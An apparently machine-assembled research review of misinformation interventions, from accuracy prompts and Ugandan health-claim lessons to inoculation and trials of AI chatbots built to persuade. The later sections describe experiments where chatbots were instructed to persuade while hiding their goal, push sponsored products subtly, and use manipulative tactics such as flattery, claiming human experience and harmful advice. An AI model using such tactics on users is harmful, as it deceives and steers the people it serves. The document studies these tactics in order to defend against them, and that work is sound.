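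This evidence counts against the idea that reasoning generally makes partisans more gullible, but it doesn't show that party loyalty is unimportant. In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, whether a headline favored people's own party affected their willingness to share it three times as much as whether it was true. Arechar and colleagues found that people who thought political opinions should follow evidence more than the party line were better at judging headlines, which suggests that motives matter as well as reasoning.

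Researchers disagree about whether prompts work for conservatives. Pennycook and Rand detected no difference by party in their more representative samples, but they found a smaller effect among Republicans recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the replication, the prompt had a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, though the difference between the parties could be due to chance. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a study in which prompts had no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters.

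People of any political leaning can act on a prompt only if they can recognise a false story. Pennycook and Rand found that prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least plausible (average correlation 0.77). They acknowledge that prompts won't help if most of a group believes the false claim. This limits what a prompt could do about the beetroot message, which is plausible and describes a real study.

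In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), Chinese readers were more willing to share a false claim when they had wrongly judged it to be true. The paper treats this as consistent with inattention, but it fits confusion at least as well, since these readers had just considered whether the claim was true and got it wrong.

### How long a prompt lasts

The effect of accuracy prompts seems to weaken after the first few headlines but last through a short session. Pennycook and Rand could track the order of headlines in eight of their experiments. In those, the prompt improved discernment by 6.5 points on the 100-point scale for the first four headlines and by 4.5 for the rest. A test for steady decline just missed significance, as did a similar test in the replication. Roozenbeek and colleagues saw some sign that most of the effect came in the first few headlines, but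 they describe that analysis as exploratory.

The best evidence over longer periods comes from the preprint by Lin and colleagues, which reports trials of accuracy reminders shown as advertisements. In the first trial, a team at Meta randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users to see either reminders or ordinary ads. Users in the reminder group saw an average of three reminders over three weeks. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the first reminder reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6 percent. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect.

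We would expect that if each reminder works only briefly. Suppose someone spends an hour a day on Facebook and sees three reminders in three weeks, and each reminder lowers their sharing of false content by 2.6 percent for an hour. The reminders would cover 3 of their 21 hours, so the overall reduction would be about 0.4 percent, which is very hard to detect.

Repeated reminders can keep working over time. The second set of trials by Lin and colleagues covered 75,763 active Twitter users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about a "deep state" or hashtags linked to an anti-vaccination protest. The researchers ran ads for 8 to 22 days, showing people about three reminders a day drawn from 50 videos. People assigned to the ads shared 3.7 percent less low-quality content. Only about 60 percent of them saw any of the ads, and the estimated reduction for those people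 was 6.3 percent. The effect showed no sign of fading during the campaign.

Another trial with 81,290 less active users, who had not shared poor sources recently, found no effect. When the researchers combined all the Twitter trials, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that reminders should go to people likely to share false news, because other people have no such sharing to reduce.

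In its statement, the American Psychological Association warns that nudges seem to become less effective the more often people see them. The Twitter campaign may have avoided this by varying its videos, but the researchers did not compare varied videos with repeated ones. Combining several prompts before a survey may also help. In Pennycook and Rand's analysis, combined prompts reduced sharing of false headlines by 16.5 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for rating one headline. These figures come from different sets of experiments, so the extra prompts may not explain the whole difference.

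None of these trials tested people weeks after the last prompt. The Twitter campaign measured sharing only while the ads were running, and *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022), a review by Pennycook and Rand, calls for more work on how long the effects last and whether people get used to the prompts. The Facebook result looks like that of a nudge by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's criterion, because no change was detectable while reminders were rare. Months of frequent reminders might still build a habit of checking, but nobody has shown that they do.

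People also have little to learn from a prompt. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that it contains no training in recognising misinformation. It doesn't seem to change people's values either. At the end of the first two prompt experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, people who had seen the prompt rated accurate sharing as no more important than the control group did.

### Prompts combined with training

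Training and prompts should work better together if people need both the ability to recognise a bad claim and a reminder to use it. *Inoculation* trains people to resist a misleading technique by showing them a weakened example of it in advance. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people on inoculation against emotional manipulation. The training helped people identify the manipulation, but it helped them tell true from false only when it came with an accuracy prompt.

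One likely reason is that emotional language doesn't reliably indicate whether a headline is true, since even a dull headline about school budgets may be false. Someone who has learned to notice the frightening language in a headline about a school fire still has to ask whether the fire happened, and the prompt reminds them to ask.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a similar combination with 749 American adults. One group learned about 13 persuasion methods common in false claims, such as appeals to fear or authority, and practised spotting them. They also read that a claim can use these methods and still be true. Other groups got an accuracy prompt, parts of the training or nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how believable they found 20 claims. The table shows how much each intervention widened the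 gap between ratings of true and false claims, compared with no intervention.

| | All claims | Claims on unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | +0.12 (−0.22 to 0.46) | +0.07 (−0.29 to 0.43) |
| Training with the reminder | +0.23 (could be chance) | +0.42 (0.03 to 0.80) |

The training had a detectable benefit only on unfamiliar topics, and it did not reduce belief in true claims. The prompt had no detectable benefit on either measure. This is consistent with the inattention account, because everyone in the experiment was rating believability and so was already thinking about accuracy, which left little for a reminder to add. Prompts help people apply the judgment they have when they are distracted, which is different from improving that judgment.

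A prompt can also be a baseline for judging more elaborate help. In a blog post on "stop and think" designs, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that their effect shows how much people gain just from paying attention, and that researchers should measure other aids against it. In an exploratory analysis by Guo and colleagues, training beat the accuracy prompt by 0.35 points on unfamiliar topics, at the edge of significance, and by 0.11 points overall, which could easily be chance.

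## Teaching people to judge claims, from Ugandan schools to inoculation

An accuracy prompt reminds people to use judgment they already have. Teaching them to judge better takes longer, but it can work. In 2016, children aged 10 to 12 in Uganda had nine lessons on how to judge health claims. A year later, they still did much better on a test of this skill than children at other schools. That delay is far longer than the week or so in the AI trials by Contractor and Reyes and by Trattner.

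It is less clear how much the children used the skill outside the test. One way to compare this sort of training is by how far from the lesson it still works. The closest test uses the same examples as the lesson. The next uses new examples of the same kind, and the third moves to a different subject. In the furthest test, people face somebody who is trying to change their minds.

### Nine lessons and a comic book

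The lessons, called Informed Health Choices, cover twelve ideas. Six are about weak reasons for believing a treatment works or is safe, such as one person's recovery, an expert's opinion or generations of use. Five are about fair comparisons between treatments, and the last is that most treatments do both good and harm. Readers could have used two of these ideas to spot the flaws in the beetroot message: a study needs an appropriate comparison, and a small study can mislead.

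Two papers titled *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* report on a trial in central Uganda. The first, from 2017, gives the results at the end of term, and the second, by Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), gives the results a year later. The researchers invited a random sample of 170 schools, and 120 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 60 to the lessons and 60 to carry on as usual. Teachers attended a two-day workshop, then taught one 80-minute lesson a week from a textbook built around a comic story about two children, John and Julie.

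The test had 24 multiple-choice questions, two on each idea. Someone who guessed every answer would get 39 percent right on average. Children needed 13 correct answers to pass and 20 to show what the researchers called mastery. Teachers did not see the questions before the end of term, so they couldn't prepare children for them.

| | Lessons | No lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, end of term | 62% | 43% |
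| Average score, a year later | 69% | 53% |
| Passed, end of term | 69% | 27% |
| Passed, a year later | 80% | 51% |
| Mastery, end of term | 19% | 1% |
| Mastery, a year later | 29% | 5% |

The adjusted difference in average scores was 20 points at the end of term and 17 a year later, or roughly 1.2 and 0.95 SD. Contractor and Reyes estimated a smaller average gain, 0.19 SD, across trials of learning with AI, but those trials mostly compared two ways of studying the same thing. The Ugandan control schools taught nothing about judging health claims, and their pupils scored little better than chance at the end of term.

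Nsangi and colleagues also report that the lessons raised the pass rate a year later by 39.5 percentage points, although the pass rates of the two groups of children who took the test differed by only 29 points. The benefit is large by either measure. The researchers got the higher figure by converting an odds ratio back into percentages, using a statistical model that allows for differences between schools.

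The gap narrowed partly because the control group improved by 10 points over the year. The researchers considered several explanations, including better reading and practice from taking the same test before, but none convinced them. Some of the taught group's rise from 62 to 69 percent presumably had the same cause, so it is hard to tell from that rise whether the lessons kept working after they ended.

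Many children also missed the second test, especially in the schools without lessons, where only 45 percent took it, compared with 62 percent in the schools with lessons. To see how much this could matter, the researchers removed the top-scoring 17 percent of the taught group, as if the missing control children would all have done as well as them. The taught group was still 6 points ahead. That scenario is very unlikely, so missing children probably don't explain most of the effect.

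Many of the children who took the lessons still gave wrong answers a year later. Only 32 percent of them answered both questions about the need for appropriate comparisons correctly, against 10 percent of the other children. On the questions about small studies, the figures were 50 and 33 percent. Children who read well gained 19 points from the lessons, compared with 11 for those who lacked basic reading skills.

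### What the children said they did

The 2017 paper left the effect on real health choices to later research. A year later, Nsangi and colleagues asked the children what they intended to do and what they had done, but did not observe them making any choices.

The differences were small. Sixty-six percent of the taught children said they would be likely to find out what a claim was based on, compared with 58 percent of the others. The taught children were hardly more likely to say they would check whether a claim came from a study comparing treatments, although the gap on that question had been clear at the end of term. Fifty-four percent of them said they had considered the basis of the last claim they had heard, compared with 49 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no surer of the benefits and drawbacks of the last treatment they had used.

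This doesn't show that the lessons failed to change behaviour, since children of this age seldom choose their own treatments. But the large gain on the test isn't evidence of an equally large gain in daily life. Nsangi and colleagues doubt that a single set of lessons will have large long-term effects on people's decisions or health. They propose returning to the same ideas in later school years and adding harder ones.

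### Is there a general skill to teach?

People have long disagreed about what lessons like these teach. Some think that someone who learns to ask "compared with what?" about medicines can ask it about anything. Others think good judgment depends mostly on knowing the subject, so practice with medicines will do little for judgments about crime or the economy.

The Ugandan test included two questions on an idea the lessons hadn't covered, that something can happen after a treatment without the treatment having caused it. Thirty-six percent of the taught children got both right, compared with 27 percent of the others, so the benefit went somewhat beyond the twelve ideas in the lessons. But the taught children were also better readers, which may have helped them with any question, and the untaught idea was still about health.

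The researchers also checked national exam results, expecting better marks in English and science, but found little difference. In the term after the lessons, the estimated effect on total marks was a gain of 1 point, with an interval from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 5.4. Some British programmes that teach thinking skills had improved school results, but they differed from the Ugandan lessons, and the Ugandan exam records were incomplete.

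School exams are a poor way to settle the disagreement anyway, because a child can understand fair comparisons and still not know how to divide fractions. The trial did not include a better test, such as asking the same children whether a new fertiliser had really improved a farmer's crop or whether a politician's policy had reduced crime.

Nsangi and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis of critical-thinking teaching by Abrami and colleagues as showing improvements in other primary schools, but note that such studies took place in high-income countries and that few tested children a year later. They also cite it to caution readers about their own method, because researchers who write a test for their own study may find larger effects than those who use an established test of critical thinking. In Uganda, the same team designed both the lessons and the test.

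### Older students in three countries

In 2022, the researchers tried a shorter course in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda with students who were mostly 15 or 16. Teachers used a website to give ten lessons on nine ideas. Each lesson was meant to take 40 minutes, though many ran over. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) pooled the three trials, which covered 244 schools and 11,344 students.

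At the end of term, 58 percent of students who had the lessons passed an 18-question test, compared with 26 percent of those who did not. A year later the figures were 53 and 29 percent. The benefit was largest in Rwanda. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that the pass rates there after a year were 50.5 and 19.5 percent.

Chesire and colleagues conclude that students retained 88 percent of what they had learned. They base this on the pass rate among students who took the lessons, which fell from 58 to 53 percent, after subtracting the roughly 11 percent expected to pass by guessing. This ignores the improvement in the control group. The adjusted gap between the groups, which measures the lessons' effect, fell from 33 to 26 points, so about three quarters of the effect remained.

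The paper appears to understate retention for one of the nine ideas, the warning that treatments rarely have large, dramatic effects. It reports 50 percent, based on 21.3 percent of students answering both questions correctly a year later, but the count beside that percentage, 1,270 out of 4,324, is 29.4 percent. Using 29.4 percent, retention would be 89 percent, close to that of the other ideas.

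The younger children's scores had risen over the year, while the older students' scores fell. The primary course took about 12 hours, compared with 7 for the older students' course, and gave every child an exercise book, so the children practised answering questions. Such practice helped people remember more in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment with short passages. Chesire and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the different results, but the two courses also differed in their pupils, countries and content.

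The follow-up included a test closer to daily life, in which the researchers asked ten randomly chosen students from each school to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week, say what it was based on and judge how reliable it was. Among students who got the earlier steps right, 62 percent of those who had taken the lessons judged the claim's reliability correctly, compared with 42 percent of the others. Counting everyone who took part, only about 23 percent of students who had taken the lessons got every step right, compared with about 12 percent of the others.

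Students then gave their reasons for following the claim or ignoring it, and the two groups barely differed. Personal experience was a reason for 84 percent of students who had taken the lessons and 90 percent of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the nine ideas was that personal experience alone isn't enough. Students could know that and still give weight to their own experience, but their answers offer little sign that the lessons changed how they decided.

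The lessons may also have misled some students. Half the teachers said they had sometimes or often seen students rely on the unreliable claims that the lessons used as bad examples. This question had no comparison group, so their answers can't show how much harm the lessons did. But they do suggest that students taught with false claims may remember the claims and forget what was wrong with them.

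### Inoculation, and how quickly it fades

The Informed Health Choices lessons teach what good evidence looks like, while inoculation teaches people how others might mislead them. The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation in 1961, by analogy with a vaccine. Komissarov (2026) explains in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that people first realise that someone could attack what they believe, then practise answering a weak version of the attack. McGuire found that this protected a belief better than giving people more reasons in favour of it.

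Komissarov also cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010), which found that the protection extended to arguments the training had not covered. This is encouraging, but people can resist an argument without judging it well. McGuire's method protects whatever people already believe, so someone who wrongly thinks a vaccine is dangerous could learn to resist the evidence that it is safe.

More recent versions try to avoid this by teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques instead of defending particular beliefs. In one field experiment, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues placed 90-second videos before other videos on YouTube. The videos showed mild examples of emotional language, false choices between two options, and scapegoating. About 5.4 million users saw them, at around five cents a view, and became better at identifying manipulative content.

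Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, note that inoculation has its largest measured effects on recognizing a technique, which is related to resisting it but doesn't guarantee resistance. Someone can notice that an advertisement for a burglar alarm is trying to frighten them and still buy the alarm, and they may be right to buy it if the fear is justified.

Studies disagree on whether inoculation improves discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. According to Guo and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues found that it does. A reanalysis of inoculation games by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham instead found that the games made people more sceptical but no more discerning. Both analyses measured discernment separately from general suspicion, so confusion between them doesn't explain the disagreement. The choice of studies might,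 since the second analysis covered only games. Some forms of inoculation therefore probably improve discernment, but a fall in belief in false headlines is not enough to show it.

The effect also fades as people forget the training, unless they repeat it in sessions often called boosters, according to work by Maertens and colleagues (2025) that Menzner and Leidner cite. The Ugandan children kept much of their advantage for a year, but they had 12 hours of lessons, and it would be surprising if the effect of a 90-second video lasted as long.

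People who distrust whoever provides the training may see it as manipulation, and Menzner and Leidner warn that the training can then backfire. This is one reason to teach techniques without attaching them to a political side.

Komissarov would extend inoculation to the faults of AI assistants, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. In this account, learners start out impressed, get misled by a confident mistake, and then learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask an expert. Warning them that chatbots make things up would not be enough, because they need to experience it themselves. This is plausible, but the support so far comes from informal observations of Komissarov's own courses, without a test or a comparison group.

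### The misinformation playbook

Most inoculation researchers decide for themselves which techniques to teach. Guo and colleagues, whose training helped people more than an accuracy prompt did on unfamiliar topics, instead drew theirs from 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. GPT-4o labelled the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two of the researchers then sorted some 28,000 different labels into 48 strategies and 13 broader groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65 percent of claims.

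These counts describe the claims that fact-checkers pick, and only 4 percent of those claims were rated true, so the counts can't show whether a method is more common in false claims than in true ones. True claims can use these methods too, as when a hospital leaflet appeals to authority. If a method is just as common in true claims, spotting it gives no reason for doubt, so it made sense for Guo and colleagues to add their reminder that a persuasive claim can still be true.

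In an experiment with language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was taught the 13 methods without the reminder. It then rated true claims as less believable and false claims as no less believable. With the reminder, it did better on both. People seem to have been less prone to doubting true claims, since their average belief in them was almost identical in all five groups.

The full training's average benefit was not statistically significant. On a secondary measure, the chance that someone rated a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 percent, which was only just significant.

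There is stronger evidence that the benefit depended on how familiar participants were with the topic (p = 0.0004), which Guo and colleagues had planned in advance to test. On familiar topics the gain was only 0.04 points, about a tenth of the gain on unfamiliar ones. That makes sense if people who know the facts don't need clues from the wording. However, participants rated their familiarity after the training, and the training could have affected how familiar the topics seemed.

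Participants also had to explain each rating. After the full training, they named one of the methods in 4.1 percent of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3 percent without any training. So about 96 percent of the explanations after the training didn't mention a method that people had studied minutes earlier. Some may have noticed one without writing it down, but it is still hard to be confident that they would use the methods unprompted a month later.

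The experiment could not test that, because everyone rated the claims in the same session. The false claims were also all written by AI, so the training may work differently on ones written by people. About 15 percent of participants in the groups that studied the methods dropped out, compared with 8 percent in the other groups, which may have left the trained groups more motivated.

### How far up the ladder

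None of these studies gets people to the top rung.

| Training | Furthest clear gain | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ugandan primary lessons | New health questions, after a year | Claims about other subjects; no gain in school exams |
| Secondary lessons | Health claims from daily life, after a year | Little sign of different reasons for acting |
| YouTube videos | Spotting the techniques taught | Whether people resist them |
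| Playbook training | New claims on unfamiliar topics, at once | Whether the gain lasts |

Older inoculation experiments in McGuire's tradition come closest, because they follow the training with a real attempt to change people's minds. But that attempt is a prepared message, which doesn't adapt to people's objections. Menzner and Leidner also cite recent evidence that success in controlled experiments doesn't always carry over to real settings.

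Most of these tests ask people to judge a claim but not to find the evidence behind it. Someone who receives the beetroot message has to find the study before she can see what is wrong with it. Training in lateral reading, fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page to check other sources, covers that step.

A year after the lessons, 82 percent of the secondary school students said they had used what they learned to challenge their parents or other adults at home, and 77 percent said they had challenged a teacher. Nobody recorded who was right, or whether the students gave way when the adults argued back. To find out whether people give way when they should, researchers could ask both trained and untrained people to talk with someone who defends a false claim and with someone who defends a true one. Both conversations are needed because someone who also resists the true claim has only become harder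 to persuade.

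## Tests against AI that tries to persuade or steer the user

Several recent experiments carry out half of that test by having people talk with an AI that tries to change their minds or steer their choices. Telling people what the AI was trying to do roughly halved its effect on their political views, but telling them only that it was an AI, or that a product was sponsored, did little. None of these experiments shows that a warning makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, or that it still protects them in later conversations without a warning.

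### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each persuader moved their ratings, compared with people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

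| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters who had researched the issues | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still didn't match the AI. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

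The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

People showed little sign of being able to spot false claims, which would have given them some protection. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". The fact-checking was automated, so its mistakes could hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

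The effects had also mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate the policies again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation may therefore do little lasting harm, but the effect could still matter if someone votes the next day or talks to the AI often.

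### Warning people about the AI's purpose

Psychologists use *forewarning* to mean telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them. Unlike inoculation, it doesn't give them a weakened example to practise on. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short, one-paragraph forewarning with 3,208 Americans. They warned people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

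People gave their views, had at least three exchanges with an AI that argued against those views, and gave their views again. If someone started near the middle of the scale, the AI argued for a side chosen at random. In the second study, some people also learned which side the AI would take.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,992 | 1,216 |
| AI model | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4.5 |
| Topic | Housing and zoning | One of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty |
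| Outcome, 0 to 100 | Average of four opinions and a choice between two charities | One opinion |
| Effect of the general warning, in points | −1.8 (−2.9 to −0.7) | −3.2 (−6.5 to 0.04) |
| Effect when people also knew the AI's side | Not tested | −3.5 (−6.9 to −0.1) |

Knowing the AI's side made no detectable difference beyond the general warning, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

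Across both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60 percent. They also give the reduction as 2.06 points, while people without a warning moved 8.42 points on average. The 2.06-point reduction is only about 24 percent of 8.42 because the three figures are separate averages that don't all weight the studies and topics the same way.

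An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Shift without a warning | Reduction in points | Reduction in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, very precise | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Study B, less precise | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Average | 8 | 2.4 | 50% |

Here the warning halves the shift in both studies, but dividing the average reduction of 2.4 points by the average shift of 8 points gives only 30 percent. This is because the average reduction gives Study A nine times the weight of Study B, since Study A's estimate is more precise, while the average shift weights the two studies equally.

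Something similar probably happened in the real analysis. Study 1's interval is about a third as wide as Study 2's, which would give it roughly nine times the weight in a standard average. The pooled estimate of 2.06 points is close to Study 1's 1.8. The interval for the 8.42-point shift without a warning runs from 0.5 to 16.3, so that shift must have varied a great deal between studies and topics. "Roughly half" is therefore a fair summary of the relative effect, but the absolute effect was only a few points.

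The shift without a warning also includes any drift back from extreme answers as well as persuasion, because the AI usually argued against people's starting position, as in the conspiracy experiments. A warning can't prevent that drift, so it may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. But warned people may have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible.

The warning did not noticeably reduce people's trust in AI. Their average rating on a 100-point scale fell by 0.8 points more than the control group's, with an interval from 2.4 points more to 0.7 points less. So people seem to have become warier of this conversation but not of AI in general.

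Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found an effect of similar relative size in Britain and also tested what people need to know. Each of 1,500 adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers told everyone that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The groups differed only in what else they saw on the screen.

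| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI since August 2026. The trial suggests that this rule will do little to protect people from chatbots they already recognise as AI.

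Knowing the chatbot's purpose and instructions did help, even though everyone could have guessed that a campaign's chatbot would favour its policy. People in that group silently argued against the chatbot more and found it more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. The instructions they saw included the order to hide the goal, so the trial can't separate the effect of knowing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them from the effect of knowing that it was meant to hide this. Orchinik and Rand's general warning mentioned no such order, which suggests that knowing the chatbot might try to persuade them can be enough.

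### Labels and warnings with weaker effects

Earlier research had also found that labels offered little protection. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages moved people's views of policies by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved.

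*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes more mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still change their views because of it.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested popup warnings about political advertisements tailored to people's personalities. In three studies, the warnings had no meaningful impact on how persuasive the advertisements were.

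Warnings did little in a shopping experiment too. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people who often read ebooks to choose one from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time if sponsorship didn't affect their choices. Afterwards, people could say whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score is the average share of each person's named books that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no favouritism as zero.

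| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

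The warning and labels together nearly doubled the detection score but lowered the rate at which users chose sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the change between about 12 points lower and 1 point higher. Without the warning, the chatbot raised that rate about 41 points above the 20 percent baseline. The warning may have removed a modest part of that effect, but it almost certainly didn't halve it.

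One likely reason the results differ from those of the political experiments is that a wary voter can keep the opinion she started with, while a shopper who has just started browsing may have no preference to return to. The shopper also has less reason to resist, because "sponsored" doesn't mean bad, and these sponsored books were on average as good as the others. Salvi and colleagues found that people were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar, however they had shopped. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, including the one with warnings and labels.

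### A watchdog in the conversation

People who are warned before a conversation still don't know which messages will be manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that appears beside a chatbot and barks when a separate language model detects a manipulative message. They tested it with 150 Americans, comparing live warnings with a briefing before the conversation.

Each participant did two tasks with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. They planned a week in Paris over 15 turns, then spent 13 turns researching the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. At five fixed turns in each task, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use a manipulative tactic, known in design research as a *dark pattern*. GPT-4o chose the wording and was otherwise helpful. Two people checked a sample of the messages, and each found a dark pattern in 88 percent of those meant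 to contain one.

After each manipulative message, people accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion, or chose between two named options. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative. The table gives the results for each tactic across all groups.

| Tactic | GPT-4o's instructions | Followed the AI | Flagged the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Compliment the person's taste, then suggest something | 77% | 4% |
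| Claiming human experience | Describe a memory or physical sensation as its own | 73% | 14% |
| Sneaking | Bring in an unrequested topic as if it followed naturally | 68% | 2% |
| Harmful advice | Encourage overeating on holiday, or showing clients' names in the presentation | 60% | 2% |
| Brand bias | Describe one option warmly and the other in one plain sentence | 29% | about 7%* |

*Worked out from the other flagging rates.

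The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

- **No help:** people did the tasks without AI Watchdog.
- **Early briefing:** before the tasks, people read descriptions of the five tactics.
- **Early briefing with an exercise:** they also had to write a manipulative message of their own.
- **Live warning:** when the dog barked, it named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the message. People could dismiss it and carry on.
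- **Live warning with a reply:** people saw the same kind of warning but had to write an answer before continuing.

The exercise and the required reply both used cognitive forcing, which had reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that live warnings that required a reply would protect people best.

| Group | Followed the AI's steer | Manipulative messages flagged (average) |
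|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Early briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Early briefing with an exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning with a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the live warning that required no reply made people significantly less likely to follow the AI. When people had to reply, the result did not differ significantly from either no help or the live warning alone. The median number of manipulative messages flagged was zero in every group, and 80 percent of people flagged none.

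### What thirty people per group can show

The 18-point drop with live warnings remained significant after the researchers corrected for comparing many pairs of groups. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95 percent interval of 8 to 28 points. The warnings probably did reduce compliance, but small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so the true drop may well be smaller.

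By the same calculation, adding a required reply to the live warning could have lowered compliance by about 1 more point or raised it by as much as 20. So it looks unlikely to have helped much, but the trial can't show whether the reply was harmless or undid most of the warning's effect. The trial also doesn't show that the early briefings failed. Each lowered compliance by about 12 points, which fell just short of significance after the correction.

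With groups this small, even an experiment that compared only two of them would miss a real difference of 10 points about half the time, and would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore treat the flagging results only as evidence against large effects. The early briefings may have helped a minority of people notice manipulation, since the average flagging rate was about 10 percent after a briefing and 4 percent without help.

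False alarms may explain why the required reply didn't help. At the reported error rates, the dog gave each person about 13 warnings, about a third of them on turns where the researchers had not planned any manipulation. Dismissing a false alarm took only a second or two, but people who had to write an answer each time may have become tired or started typing anything to get past it, since the researchers set no minimum length. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't measure effort or attention.

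Tao and colleagues found that students rejected more flawed suggestions when they had to justify their decision in writing. AI Watchdog instead prompted people to answer a question about the message, which they could do thoughtfully and still accept the suggestion.

### Why noticing and resisting came apart

Live warnings changed what people chose without increasing how often they flagged messages. When asked afterwards how much manipulation had been present, people who had received the warnings gave no higher ratings than the others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

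Part of the gap probably comes from the measure. Clicking a flag took extra effort and earned nothing, so people could notice a tactic without reporting it. People who got live warnings had even less reason to click, because the dog had already pointed out the message. People without help had not read descriptions of the tactics, so some may not have known what counted as manipulation.

But there are also good reasons why the two might differ. One hotel in the Paris task had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative, but the chatbot described it more warmly. Half the people without help chose it, compared with 13 percent of those with live warnings. A warning could have led someone to check the publicly available ratings and choose the better hotel without deciding that the chatbot had manipulated them. Those percentages represent about 15 people and 4 people, so the result needs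 repeating.

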